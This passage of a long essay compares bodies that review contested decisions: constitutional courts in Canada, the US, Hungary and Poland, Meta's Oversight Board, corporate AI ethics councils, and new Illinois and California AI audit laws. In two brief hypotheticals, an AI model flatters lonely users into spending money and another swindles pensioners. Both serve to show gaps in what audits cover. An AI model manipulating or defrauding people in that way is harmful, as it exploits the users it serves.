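2. Suitability: is it reasonable to suppose that the law will help to achieve the goal? Both again said yes.
3. Necessity: could the government achieve the goal in a way that limits the right less? McLachlin found no alternative that would substantially achieve it without photographs. Abella thought the province had not shown this, and that its own proposals wiped out the right completely because they all involved taking a photograph.
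4. Balance: are the law's benefits worth the harm to the right? McLachlin said yes and Abella said no.

McLachlin treated the last question as decisive, although she noted that the legal scholar Peter Hogg had found no case decided on it. Ginn (2015), in *Alberta v Hutterian Brethren of Wilson Colony*, observes that courts had largely ignored this question before, and that the majority arguably played down the harm to the colony.

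The value judgment is easiest to see in the balancing, because religious freedom and protection from fraud have no common unit. McLachlin thought the colony could hire drivers, which would cost money and reduce its self-sufficiency but still leave members a "meaningful choice" about following their religion. Abella thought this was not a real choice, because the colony's independence was part of its religious life. The two judges gave the same evidence different weights, much as the ethics consultants did in Fox and Stocking's study.

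Values also enter earlier, when judges describe the law's aim. More than 700,000 people in Alberta had no driving licence, so their faces were not in the database either. If the aim was to reduce identity theft in the province, adding 250 Hutterites would cut the number of missing faces by less than 0.04%. If the aim was to match every licence to one face, any exemption would defeat it. McLachlin chose the second description, and Abella's comparison makes most sense under the first. The appeal judges who sided with the colony had chosen a third aim, road safety, to which identity theft was barely relevant. The test contains no rule for choosing between these descriptions, but the choice largely determines whether the law was necessary.

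The judges also disagreed about how much proof the province needed. Abella pointed out that the exemption had lasted 29 years without any evidence that it had harmed the licensing system. McLachlin replied that governments could pass few laws if they had to wait for proof that each would work. When there is little evidence, the side that has to prove its case usually loses, so a judge who decides how much proof to demand is also deciding which mistake would be worse.

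The judges published their reasons in 203 numbered paragraphs, nearly half of them in dissent, so anyone can see where they disagreed. This is rarely possible with a research board. The lower courts had asked whether Alberta had accommodated the colony as far as it reasonably could, a question they took from an earlier religious freedom case. McLachlin, writing for the majority, ruled that this question suits decisions about individuals but not laws that apply to everyone. Her ruling is a precedent that lower courts in Canada have to follow, even if their judges find Abella's dissent more convincing.

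### Whether judges should have this power

The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin defended judicial review by calling courts a "forum of principle". Legislators may neglect a small group because it has few votes, but judges have to listen to its argument and answer it with reasons. About 250 Hutterite drivers in Alberta were unlikely to swing an election, yet they made the province justify itself in three courts.

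One of Waldron's two objections to judicial review, in *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (2006), is that there is no reason to expect courts to protect rights better than legislatures do. He argues that court cases distract people from the moral question with side issues about precedents and the wording of texts. In the 1960s the British Parliament relaxed the law on abortion, legalised homosexual acts between consenting adults and abolished the death penalty, all after serious debate and without any court having the power to strike down its laws. American courts, by contrast, struck down about 170 labour laws between 1880 and 1935.

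Waldron's second objection is that judicial review treats citizens unequally. Judges disagree about rights as other people do, and they settle their disagreements by voting, as in the Hutterite case, which was decided four to three. Citizens have an equal say in electing a legislature, but they don't elect the judges or hold them to account. A court therefore still relies on majority rule instead of replacing it with principle, and its majority is much smaller. Waldron quotes Dworkin's admission that the justices' insight into these questions is "not spectacularly special".

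Waldron limits his argument to societies where democratic institutions and courts work well, and where most people take rights seriously but disagree about what their rights are. He also objects only to courts overriding laws that an elected legislature has passed. Alberta's photograph rule was a regulation, which the government made without a debate in the legislature, so his objection has less force there.

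He allows that some countries may need judicial review because prejudice about race, sex or religion distorts their lawmaking. This exception could be large, because most people in a country may care about rights in general and still pay little attention to those of an unpopular minority, which is then most likely to need a court.

*In Defense of Judicial Review* also replies that an unfair procedure may be worth having if it produces better decisions. Waldron calls the evidence about outcomes inconclusive and thinks the arguments about procedure all count against courts. But someone who wants to abolish judicial review should also show that its harm to democracy outweighs any gain in protecting rights. Nobody can measure that gain if Hutchinson (2009), who takes a more strongly democratic position than Waldron, is right to doubt that anyone has reliable grounds for knowing which decisions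 about rights are correct.

Defenders of judicial review can also argue that some mistakes are worse than others. Criminal courts let some guilty people go free so that fewer innocent people go to prison, and a country might similarly accept more mistakes overall in return for fewer violations of rights. Suppose a legislature passes 100 laws, ten of which violate someone's rights. A court strikes down seven of those ten, but also nine of the 90 good laws. The number of mistakes rises from ten to 12, counting the three bad laws left in force and the nine good laws struck down. The court still does more good than harm if keeping a bad law is more than 9/7 (about 1.3) times as bad as losing a good one.

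This argument is strong when a law's critics have rights at stake and its supporters have only convenience. It's weaker when the law itself protects people's rights, as many would say of the labour laws that American courts struck down. In the abortion dispute, both sides say they are defending a right.

### Justices' ideology

If judges' own values decide hard cases, those values should predict their votes. But researchers often judged how liberal a justice was from the justice's votes, which makes the prediction circular. *Ideological Values and the Votes of U.S. Supreme Court Justices* (Segal and Cover, 1989) avoided this by scoring how liberal or conservative each nominee appeared in newspaper editorials written before Senate confirmation. It then compared the scores with the justices' later votes in civil liberties cases. The correlation was 0.80, so a justice's reputation before joining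 the Court accounted for about 64% (0.80 squared) of the variation in justices' voting records.

The later *Ideological Values and the Votes of U.S. Supreme Court Justices Revisited* added 13 justices and found a strong correlation between ideological values and votes for justices appointed by presidents from Eisenhower to the first Bush. Segal's *All Relationships Dissipate Except This* found that the link grew stronger from the Burger Court, which ended in 1986, to the Roberts Court, which began in 2005.

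These correlations compare justices' overall records, so they can't show what decided any single case. The Supreme Court also mostly chooses cases on which the law is unclear, and ideology probably matters less in routine ones. The results also don't show that the justices ignore the law. An editorial writer may call a nominee conservative because the nominee reads the constitution narrowly, and her votes may follow from that legal method. The difference may matter little to the person whose rights are in dispute, since the result still depends on which president filled the seat.

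All nine justices normally hear each case, so the outcome doesn't depend on whether a lenient or harsh judge is assigned, as it can in trial courts. Disagreement between the justices instead affects rulings over time, when a new appointment changes the majority.

### An economics course and its effect on colleagues

A judge's views can also change after appointment. Between 1976 and 1999, almost half of American federal judges took an intensive economics course run by the Manne Economics Institute for Federal Judges. *Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2026) examined the course's effect using all published opinions of the federal appeals courts and a million criminal sentences. It compared each judge's decisions before and after the course, so lasting differences between liberal and conservative judges cannot explain the results.

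After the course, judges used more economic language and decided economic cases more conservatively, according to the working paper by Ash and colleagues. They ruled against regulatory agencies more often and favoured weaker enforcement of laws against monopolies. They also sent more people to prison or gave them longer sentences. Judges who were already becoming more conservative might have been more likely to attend, which would exaggerate the course's effect. But the course attracted judges of all backgrounds, had more applicants than places and filled its places in order of application, so this probably explains little of the change.

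The course seems to have affected judges who never took it. Federal appeals judges usually decide cases in panels of three. In a 2017 draft, Ash and colleagues reported that judges who had taken the course influenced verdicts in criminal appeals even when another panel member wrote the opinion. Judges who sat with them also used more economic language in their own later opinions. The published article may have revised these results, and a change in vocabulary is weaker evidence of influence than a change in votes.

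This kind of influence reduces the advantage of having several judges. Suppose a third of a court's judges would allow an appeal and the rest would reject it. If three judges chosen at random vote independently, the appeal succeeds 26% of the time, compared with 33% for a single judge. The panel is therefore somewhat more predictable. But if one member always persuades the other two, the panel is no more predictable than that member alone.

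It's hard to say whether the course captured the judges. Nobody had to bribe or threaten them, and they may have learned something true about how markets work. Ash and colleagues' results show that the course changed verdicts, but not whether the verdicts became better or worse. Even so, a company that wanted less regulation could in principle achieve more by paying for a course than by arguing one case well, and the agency on the other side would have no chance to answer what the judges learned.

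### Hungary's constitutional court

A government can influence a court more directly by choosing its members. After Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won two-thirds of the seats in Hungary's parliament in 2010, it enlarged the constitutional court from 11 judges to 15. It also changed the nomination rules so that it could nominate judges without another party's support. In April 2026 Péter Magyar's party, Tisza, defeated Fidesz and also won a two-thirds majority.

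On 13 July Hungary's parliament amended the constitution by 139 votes to six, with Fidesz boycotting the vote, according to an AFP photograph caption reproduced in Šaravanja's *Mađarski parlament potvrdio suca Ustavnog suda, Fidesz najavio nove pravne bitke* (2026). The amendment removed the president, introduced a retirement age of 70 for constitutional judges, and excluded anyone who had been a member of parliament for more than 12 years. The first judge to go was Csaba Hende, Orbán's former defence minister, who had sat in parliament for Fidesz for about 20 years, taz's *Verfassungsreform in Ungarn* reports. Four more judges' terms ended on 1 September, according to HírTv's *Toroczkai László* (2026).

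Parliament replaced Hende with Pál Sonnevend, a university professor, a few days after Tisza proposed him. ČT24's *Maďarský parlament schválil nového ústavního soudce. Jako za Orbána, zní kritika* reports Amnesty International's objection that parliament had 60 days to fill the seat, yet a single party had chosen him without consulting anyone, just as under Orbán. In September parliament elected five more judges, all nominated by Tisza. Fidesz refused to take part and accused the government of arbitrarily decimating the court. Népszava's *Alkotmánybíróság* (2026) described the new judges as clearly qualified but noted that the selection rules had not changed and that judges from the Fidesz years still had a majority.

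*Magyar's Rule of Law Chainsaw Risks Cutting Down the Roots* (Jaraczewski, 2026) called the removals perilous but necessary, which seems about right. A politician with 20 years in one party is a poor choice to judge that party's laws, and if Orbán's judges had all stayed, they could have blocked the programme that voters had just chosen. But the judges now on the court, old and new, have seen that a two-thirds majority can write a rule that removes them. Tisza could have reduced this danger by requiring some opposition votes for future appointments, although a later majority of the same size could repeal that rule.

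### Poland's rival judges

In Poland the dispute is about who counts as a judge. In 2015 a new parliament, led by the Law and Justice party (PiS), chose judges for three seats on the Constitutional Tribunal that the previous parliament had lawfully filled. The president swore in the new parliament's choices. Donald Tusk's coalition, which took power in late 2023, refused to recognise the tribunal as legitimate because it believed PiS had captured the court.

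The tribunal has 15 seats and needs 11 judges for its most important cases. Infostart's *Alkotmányos káosz fenyeget Lengyelországban* (2026) reports that by early 2026 it had only nine, all elected under PiS. In March the lower house of parliament elected six more. President Karol Nawrocki, whom PiS had backed, accepted the oaths of two, which brought the tribunal to 11. His office said it had serious doubts about how parliament had elected the other four. Anews' *Poland heads for constitutional crisis as gov’t bypasses president on judge swearing-in* (2026) reports that the government replied that his role was ceremonial and that he could not pick the judges he liked.

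On 9 April all six took an oath in parliament before a notary, addressing it to President Nawrocki, who was absent. The tribunal's president let only the first two start work. According to Polityka's *Wojna pozycyjna o Trybunał*, Nawrocki's office then announced that it would ask the tribunal to decide who may receive a judge's oath. Judges elected under PiS would then form the majority deciding whether their new colleagues could join them. Thaddeus Pope objects that hospital committees in Texas judge disputes involving their own hospital, and his objection applies here too.

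By October the two sides still disagreed. Maciej Berek, a former minister in Tusk's cabinet, took his oath in parliament after Nawrocki refused to accept it. UA.News' *Maciej Berek takes oath in Sejm without Karol Nawrocki* reports that the Venice Commission, which advises European countries on constitutional law, said the president must urgently accept the oaths of judges parliament has elected. The Commission said that if he refuses, they may take the oath in his absence as long as they address and deliver it to him. UA.News' *Nawrocki says judges take office after oath before president* reports that Nawrocki maintained that nobody becomes a judge without taking the oath in his presence, and that Poland's constitution does not refer to the opinions of foreign commissions.

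Neither country meets Waldron's assumption that courts work well, so his argument doesn't directly apply to them. But both countries show a weakness in the case for judicial review. A court can protect a minority from the majority only while the majority cannot choose or dismiss enough of its judges to control it.

### How long reversals take

When a supreme court makes a mistake about rights, usually no higher court in the country can correct it, but politicians sometimes can. In Canada a legislature can pass a law that overrides certain Charter rights for five years at a time, so Alberta might have restored the photograph rule even if it had lost in court. Americans have to amend the constitution, which normally takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, or wait for the Supreme Court to overrule its earlier decision.

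| Subject | First decision | Reversal | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racial segregation | *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896) allowed it on trains, 7–1 | *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954) banned it in state schools, 9–0 | 58 years |
| Laws against gay sex | *Bowers v. Hardwick* (1986) allowed them, 5–4 | *Lawrence v. Texas* (2003) struck them down, 6–3 | 17 years |
| Abortion | *Roe v. Wade* (1973) recognised a constitutional right, 7–2 | *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022) ended it, 5–4 | 49 years |

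A Black girl who started school in the year of *Plessy* was in her sixties by the time of *Brown*. Even when the justices doubt an old decision, they can overrule it only if someone brings a new case and at least five of the nine agree to.

Published dissents preserve losing arguments for later lawyers and courts to use. Justice Harlan, the only dissenter in *Plessy*, wrote that the constitution was colour-blind, and lawyers attacking segregation later used his opinion. In *Lawrence*, the majority said that Justice Stevens's dissent in *Bowers* should have decided that case.

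When a constitutional court reverses an earlier decision, it has not necessarily corrected a mistake. If the constitution meant the same thing at both dates, one of the two decisions must be wrong, but the reversal alone doesn't show which. Someone who thinks the constitution's meaning develops with society could defend both.

Hardly anyone now defends *Plessy*, so people can confidently call *Brown* a correction, but they don't agree about abortion. Opponents of abortion think *Dobbs* corrected a grave error that had lasted half a century, while supporters of abortion rights think *Roe* was right and *Dobbs* was the error. The majority in *Dobbs* cited *Brown* as a precedent for overruling a bad decision. The three dissenters rejected the comparison and wrote that only the Court's membership had changed. A president who had promised to choose opponents of *Roe* had appointed three justices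 since 2017, and all three voted to overrule it. Since *Dobbs*, legislators and voters in each state have decided the question, much as Waldron would want. Some states have banned most abortions, and others have written a right to abortion into their constitutions.

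## Meta's Oversight Board and company ethics councils

Meta's Oversight Board is the fullest attempt by a technology company to set up something like a constitutional court. It can overrule Meta's decisions about individual posts on Facebook and Instagram, and it publishes its reasons and dissents. However, Meta writes the content rules that the Board applies and funds the Board.

### The trust and the members

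Meta, then called Facebook, announced in 2019 that it would put $130 million into a trust for the Oversight Board. The trust owns a separate company that employs the Board's staff and pays its members. Meta added $150 million in 2022. The Board said in announcing this money that the payments were irrevocable and that the trust could spend them only on running the Board.

The arrangement protects money that Meta has already paid, but Meta still decides whether to pay more. In 2024 it promised at least $30 million a year for three years, according to Tolomia's *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running through* (2026). In May 2026 it extended the funding through 2028. heise's *Meta's Oversight Board receives another 13 million US dollars* cites Reuters for the $13 million figure, which is less than half of the earlier yearly minimum. According to Social Media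 Today, the newsletter Platformer had reported a month earlier that Meta was considering ending its funding altogether.

Under the Oversight Board's bylaws (2025), Meta selects the trustees, who are three to six individuals and one trust company. The individual trustees formally appoint the Board's members. Meta helped to recruit the first members, but a committee of members now proposes candidates, and the whole Board votes on them before the trustees decide. Members serve three-year terms, up to nine years in total. The trustees can dismiss a member early only for breaking the code of conduct, not for a decision about content.

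On paper, this gives members more protection than American immigration judges have. *Just Security*'s *Facebook Bylaws for Takedown Oversight Board* raised the main objection before the Board had decided any cases: the Board's credibility depends on the independence of a trust that Facebook funds and whose trustees it appoints. The trustees have included a former judge of South Africa's Constitutional Court and a former dean of Yale Law School, who are unlikely to take orders from Meta. But Meta could influence the Board without giving orders if everyone involved knows when the funding runs out.

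### From a reported post to a ruling

In November 2025 a Facebook user posted a video in which a Labour councillor in Scotland appeared to say that refugees were welcome even if they raped women, because white people did that too. The video was probably AI-generated, since the sound didn't fully match her face. According to the Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, the councillor and another person reported the video and then appealed to Meta, but no human at Meta reviewed it at either stage. The other person then appealed to the Board.

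A committee of Board members chooses cases by majority vote. It favours cases that could affect many users, matter greatly to public debate or raise important questions about Meta's policies. Meta can also refer cases, but the Board may turn them down.

Staff assign a standard case to a panel of five members, chosen at random from those available. At least one must come from the region that the post mainly affects. The panel reads a statement from the person who appealed and an explanation from Meta, and it can consult outside experts. It deliberates in private, and every panel member must vote. The rest of the Board then reads the draft decision and can, by majority vote, send the case to a new panel.

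This last step should make the Board's verdicts more reliable. Suppose 12 of 20 members would remove a post and eight would leave it up. A random panel of five would vote to leave it up about 30% of the time, and the other members could then ask for a second panel. The bylaws don't require the Board to report how often this happens. They also keep panellists' names secret to protect them, so outsiders can't compare members as researchers compare judges.

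When the Board asked Meta about the councillor's video, the company concluded that the video broke no rules. In September 2026 the Board ordered Meta to remove it. Most members thought the video accused refugees as a group of being sexual predators, which Meta's rules on hateful conduct forbid. Meta had argued that the video referred only to some refugees. A minority thought the video was aimed at the councillor's supposed views and deserved more protection as political speech.

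The members also disagreed about what Meta should have done if the video had not been hateful. Most would have left it up with a prominent warning that it was high-risk AI content. One minority wanted a milder label, and another wanted Meta to remove it as misinformation. Even with written rules, a member's verdict depended on how they described the harm, much as the Canadian judges' verdicts on the Hutterites depended on how they described the law's aim.

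The ruling came about ten months after the user posted the video. The post had drawn more than 5,000 views, so removing it probably did little to help the councillor, though the reasoning in the ruling may affect later cases.

### Binding verdicts and advice

Meta must carry out the Board's decision on a post within seven days unless this would break the law. It must also look for identical posts in a similar context and treat them the same way if it judges that it has the technical and operational capacity. The Board usually adds recommendations about Meta's policies. Meta must respond to these publicly within 60 days but may reject them.

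Meta also controls much of what the Board can see and judge. WhatsApp, private messages and marketplace posts are outside the Board's remit unless Meta decides otherwise. Meta may withhold information from the Board that it considers unnecessary for a decision or that raises legal, privacy or safety concerns. It can change the rules on who may appeal after consulting the Board, but it needs the consent of the individual trustees. Meta needs the agreement of two-thirds of the Board's members to amend its own commitments in a way that takes a power from the Board.

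### The figures and who counted them

The Board reported receiving nearly 1.3 million appeals in 2022 and about 400,000 in 2023. It published more than 50 decisions in 2023, or roughly one for every 8,000 appeals. Meta counted 53 decisions in 2024, of which 32 were standard, two expedited and 19 summary.

The Board thus works more like a supreme court that chooses a few important cases than like an ordinary appeals service. Appeals Centre Europe, which a grant from the Oversight Board's trust helped to start, lets people in the European Union challenge decisions by several platforms. Its *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026) reports 43,000 disputes in the year to September 2026. The Centre's users are much more likely to get a hearing than people who appeal to the Board, but its rulings don't bind the platforms, so a win may not change anything.

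The Board said it overturned Meta's original decision in about 90% of its 2023 cases. The Board doesn't choose cases at random, so this rate doesn't measure how often Meta's decisions are wrong overall. Summary decisions also raise the rate, because they cover posts where Meta has already admitted a mistake. For example, if the Board had overturned Meta in 24 of its 34 other decisions in 2024 (71%), adding the 19 summary decisions would have raised the rate to 81%.

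The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* counts 317 recommendations since 2021 and lists 74% of them as "implemented, in progress or Meta reports as work it already does". MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* presents a similar figure, about 75%, as the share Meta had implemented. That overstates Meta's implementation, because a recommendation can stay in progress for a long time, and one that describes what Meta already does changes nothing.

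| | Figure | Counted by |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals received in 2023 | about 400,000 | Oversight Board |
| Decisions published in 2024 | 53 | Meta |
| Meta's original decisions overturned, 2023 cases | about 90% | Oversight Board |
| Recommendations implemented, in progress or already Meta's practice | 74% of 317 | Oversight Board, relying partly on Meta's reports |
| Recommendations Meta had answered by the end of 2025 | 326 | Meta |

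Some of the changes are real. Meta's own *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) says the company now notifies nearly all users whose posts it restricts for breaking local law. Over one year, the share it notified rose by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram. Users whose posts disappear after a government complaint need this notice if they want to object.

### Donald Trump's suspension

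On 6 January 2021, while Donald Trump's supporters were attacking the US Capitol, he posted a video and a message that praised them. Facebook removed both and suspended him, first for 24 hours and then indefinitely. Two weeks later it asked the Board whether it had been right.

In May, the Board agreed that Trump had broken Facebook's rules and that the company had been justified in suspending him, but it objected to the indefinite suspension because the rules included no such penalty. It gave Facebook six months to choose a proportionate penalty and accused it of trying to avoid its responsibilities by passing the decision to the Board. In June, Facebook set the suspension at two years and published new penalties for public figures who incite unrest. It let Trump return in early 2023.

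The ruling showed that the Board could make the company justify a decision about one of the most powerful people in the world and bring its penalties under written rules. It also showed how much the Board depends on Meta for facts. Facebook refused to answer seven of the Board's 46 questions, including some about whether its own design had spread Trump's posts more widely, and the Board, unlike a court, could not order it to answer.

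Trump sued Meta over the suspension, and in January 2025, days after he became president again, Meta agreed to pay $25 million to settle. The Board had found that Facebook was right to suspend him, but as president Trump could do Meta far more harm than the Board could.

### The policy changes of January 2025

Earlier that month, Meta had announced that it would stop paying independent fact-checkers in the United States and rely on Community Notes, which users write and rate. It relaxed its rules on speech about subjects such as immigration and gender. It also stopped searching automatically for many less serious violations and waited for users to report them.

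The Board had no power to block these changes, although they affected far more posts than it could ever review. It at first welcomed Meta's plan to revise its approach to fact-checking. In April it published rulings on 11 cases, which MLex's *Meta's policy changes reflected in new user appeal cases, Oversight Board says* describes as the first to reflect the new policies. The Board ordered Meta to remove three posts supporting anti-immigrant riots in Britain but let two American videos about transgender people stay up. It also criticised Meta for announcing the changes hastily and asked the company to assess their effects on human rights.

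The Board can only decide how Meta's current rules apply to a post. It cannot strike down a rule, as a constitutional court can strike down a law. It interprets the rules in light of international human rights standards, which gives it some independence from their wording. But Meta can rewrite a rule for future posts without anyone's permission if it dislikes the Board's rulings.

### AI-generated content

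The Board has influenced AI mainly through its advice. In February 2024 it ruled on a video edited to make President Biden look as if he were touching his granddaughter inappropriately. Meta's rule covered only AI-generated videos that showed people saying things they had not said, so the video could stay up. The Board called the rule incoherent and recommended labels for misleading content, regardless of how it was made. Meta began labelling AI content more widely that year, and the Board counts this among its achievements.

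By September 2026 the Board was calling Meta's safeguards "consistently and fundamentally inadequate". Along with the councillor's case, it decided one about a volunteer who had promoted menstrual health education in a television interview. People had altered the interview to ridicule her, according to Engadget's *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally…'*. Meta automatically closed both a report about one of the altered videos and the appeal that followed, and removed the video only after the Board got involved. Engadget also notes that Meta had made few changes to its labels and had not agreed to many of the Board's earlier recommendations about them.

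The councillor's video carried no label, apparently because the person who posted it hadn't disclosed that it was made with AI. Relying on disclosure is a weakness, since people who want to deceive have the least reason to label their videos. PetaPixel's *Meta's Oversight Board Orders the Company to Remove Deepfake Videos From Facebook* (2026) reports that the Board made nine recommendations, including warning screens and reduced distribution for high-risk content. These could help many people in the councillor's position, but Meta can reject all of them.

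The Board judges what people post, including AI-generated content, but has no authority over the AI models. It has also published a non-binding report on whether large language models stifle political speech.

### The Board in late 2026

Meta asked the Board what to consider before extending Community Notes beyond the United States. The Board warned of risks to human rights in polarised countries and during tense elections. On 9 September Meta announced a test in 16 Latin American countries, as a step towards replacing its fact-checkers there. The next day the Board urged Meta not to treat the notes as a direct replacement for fact-checking, partly because they often rely on fact-checkers' work, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes*.

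The Board has also begun to examine how Meta disables whole accounts. In June it found that one ban raised "serious questions" about due process (MediaPost, *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process*, 2026). In October the Board's co-chairs issued a statement on Meta's handling of Brazil's elections and of an Instagram account for "No Kings", an American protest movement against Trump (Oversight Board, 2026). Meta blamed technical glitches for the removal of content linked to No Kings, while critics suspected suppression (Combs, *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement*, 2026).

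The Board's members evidently still feel able to criticise Meta in public months after the latest funding decision, which is good evidence that Meta hasn't completely captured the Board. But it doesn't show whether they would choose the same cases or write the same rulings if their funding were permanent. Meta can also tolerate a good deal of criticism that it doesn't have to act on.

### Google's nine-day council

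On 26 March 2019 Google announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, a group of eight people from outside the company who would advise it on the ethics of AI, including facial recognition. The council was to meet four times that year. It had no power to stop a product, and Google could close it at any time.

More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, who led the conservative Heritage Foundation. They objected to her positions on transgender people and immigrants. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, resigned. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it had met.

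Google may have wanted a conservative member to widen the range of opinion on the council, which is a reasonable aim for a body that judges disputed values. But Google chose all eight members itself and did not explain what they could decide or how others might replace them. When people objected to one appointment, the council had no rules or record of its own to cite in its defense.

### Axon's resignations

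Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, set up an AI ethics board in 2018. The board could publish its advice but could not veto a product. In 2019 it concluded that face recognition was not reliable enough for body cameras, and Axon agreed not to sell it for that purpose.

In 2022 Axon asked its ethics board about a small trial in which police would use drones carrying Tasers. The board voted eight to four against it. A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a much broader plan to put such drones in schools. The board had little warning and urged him to hold back. Nine of the 12 members then resigned, and Axon paused the project.

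The members probably had more influence by resigning than they would have had by voting again, because their resignations made the news. But they could resign only once, and Axon kept the power to restart the project and appoint new advisers after losing the people most willing to oppose it. Smith could argue that a company should be free to propose ideas for preventing school shootings before its advisers approve them. That is a fair point about a proposal, but Axon had asked its advisers about a milder version and they had told it not to go ahead.

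### Research money at Stanford

Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review has more power over a project because it can hold up its funding (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, *Ethics and society review*, 2021). Researchers who apply for certain AI grants must write a short statement about how their project could harm society and how they would reduce that harm. A panel from several disciplines reads the statement and may ask for changes or a discussion. The Stanford institute that awards the grants releases the money only after the team completes the process.

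The review covers the long-range effects that American research ethics boards must disregard under the Common Rule. For example, if a project would be safe for its participants but its results would make mass surveillance easier, Stanford's panel can ask the researchers about that use before they begin.

In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals. Of the researchers who answered a later survey, 58% said the process had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again. These results are encouraging, but the researchers were describing their own conduct to colleagues connected with their funding. The survey also couldn't show whether the changes would prevent harm. A better test would be to have independent experts compare the original and revised plans without knowing which was which.

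The panel can delay a grant, but it can't stop a team that finds money elsewhere. The institute could end the review by awarding grants without it. But the institute has less reason to do that than a company has to ignore its advisers, because a university doesn't usually lose revenue when a project changes direction.

### Algorithm review boards

Many organisations have less visible committees of their own staff that review algorithms before or during use. *Investigating algorithm review boards for organizational responsible artificial intelligence governance* (Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort, 2024) studied these committees through interviews with 17 technical workers from companies, government, universities and non-profits. Banks and other financial firms already had thorough procedures for checking their models, and several health organisations had committees that resembled research ethics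 boards but reviewed algorithms.

Hadley and her colleagues concluded that research ethics boards alone were not enough to govern algorithms, which is consistent with the gaps in the Common Rule. The committees seemed to work best when senior managers supported them and when their reviews were part of a process staff already had to follow. The greatest obstacle was money, since a careful review can delay or stop profitable work.

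Seventeen interviews can't show how common such committees are or whether they reduce harm, and the interviewees may have worked at unusually careful organisations. The study was also done before AI agents did much of their work unsupervised. A committee that approves a model once, before launch, may never see the decisions such an agent later makes. An algorithm review board can stop only what its managers give it the authority to stop, and they can take that authority away.

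## Outside evaluators of AI developers

A company's managers can abolish its own review board, but not an audit required by law. In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require yearly independent audits of the largest AI developers. In September California passed two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, about the organisations that do such work. That month six technology companies also signed a White House accord that includes outside checks.

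| | Illinois audits (SB 315) | California verifiers (SB 813) | California registry (AB 1405) | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2028 | Criteria due by 2028 | 2029 | Signed September 2026 |
| Must developers have an audit? | Yes, if large enough | No | No, but auditors must register | No |
| Standard | The law's safety rules and the developer's own framework | Methods the evaluator proposes | Recognised industry standards, where they exist | Whether the company's controls work as intended |
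| Who chooses and pays | The developer | The assessed company may pay | The audited company may pay | The company chooses |
| Access | Everything reasonably necessary | No right of access | No right of access, but auditors must report gaps | Not specified |
| Can the evaluator stop a release? | No | No | No | No |
| Publication | Summary and redacted report | Methods, but not findings | None required | None required |

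Evaluators under these arrangements mainly check safety procedures, and none can rule on what an AI system ought to do. A company could pass every check while its model flattered lonely users into spending money, as long as its safety team did what it had promised.

### The Illinois audits

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. From January 2028, they must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and hire an auditor every year to check that they comply with these rules. California and New York already required large developers to be open about safety, but not to hire an auditor (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

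Suppose two developers test whether their models can help someone make a biological weapon. One adds safeguards if a model scores above 20% on the test, and the other only above 60%. A model that scores 50% would get safeguards at the first company but not at the second. Both companies could still pass the audit, because the act requires them to explain how they set their thresholds but doesn't set any itself. The law firm Akerman compares this to securities law, under which companies must tell investors about risks and investors then decide for themselves. Akerman also points out that the act doesn't give Illinois the power to say which models or outputs are good or bad.

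The act comes closest to judging conduct in its definition of catastrophic risk, which includes the risk that a model acting without meaningful supervision will do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. But the definition covers only single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A model that swindled 10,000 pensioners out of $5,000 each would take $50 million, far below the damage threshold.

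The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents the company has published. The company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking, which could slow a complicated audit but shouldn't prevent it.

Outsiders see less than the auditor does. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, leaving out trade secrets or details that could endanger security. DLA Piper (2026) observes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. State officials may have to rely on the company's judgment about what to remove. Even so, the company must publish much more than most research ethics boards publish about their decisions, and the report must describe the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest.

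An auditor who finds that a company has ignored its framework can't stop the company from releasing a model. According to Carahsoft's *Illinois SB 315*, only the state attorney general can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million after that. For the smallest company the act covers, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. Bad publicity, which drove customers away from Coast IRB, may be a stronger deterrent.

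### California's verifiers and auditors

Governor Gavin Newsom signed both California laws on 9 September, CIO Dive reports. SB 813 requires a state agency to decide by January 2028 how auditors can earn the title of "independent verification organization", but it does not require developers to hire one, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The law is more modest than the senator behind it, Jerry McNerney, suggested when he said in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* that it showed California was taking the lead on assessing AI's risks.

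A developer might hire an outside evaluator to help defend itself in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law counts as relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. The injured person can still argue that the audit missed something, which makes this a better rule than the one in Texas, where following the hospital committee's procedure protects doctors even if they were wrong about the patient.

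SB 813 also allows a broader review than the Illinois act requires. A verifier assesses the risks of an AI system in operation, using measures it proposes itself, and could conclude that a model was dangerous even if the developer had followed its own framework. But two verifiers with different measures could disagree about the same model, as the English research committees did about the same trial. The agency is supposed to make its criteria consistent with existing audit standards, which may help. It must also consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. It may consult consumer and labour groups, but the law doesn't guarantee them a place in the working groups.

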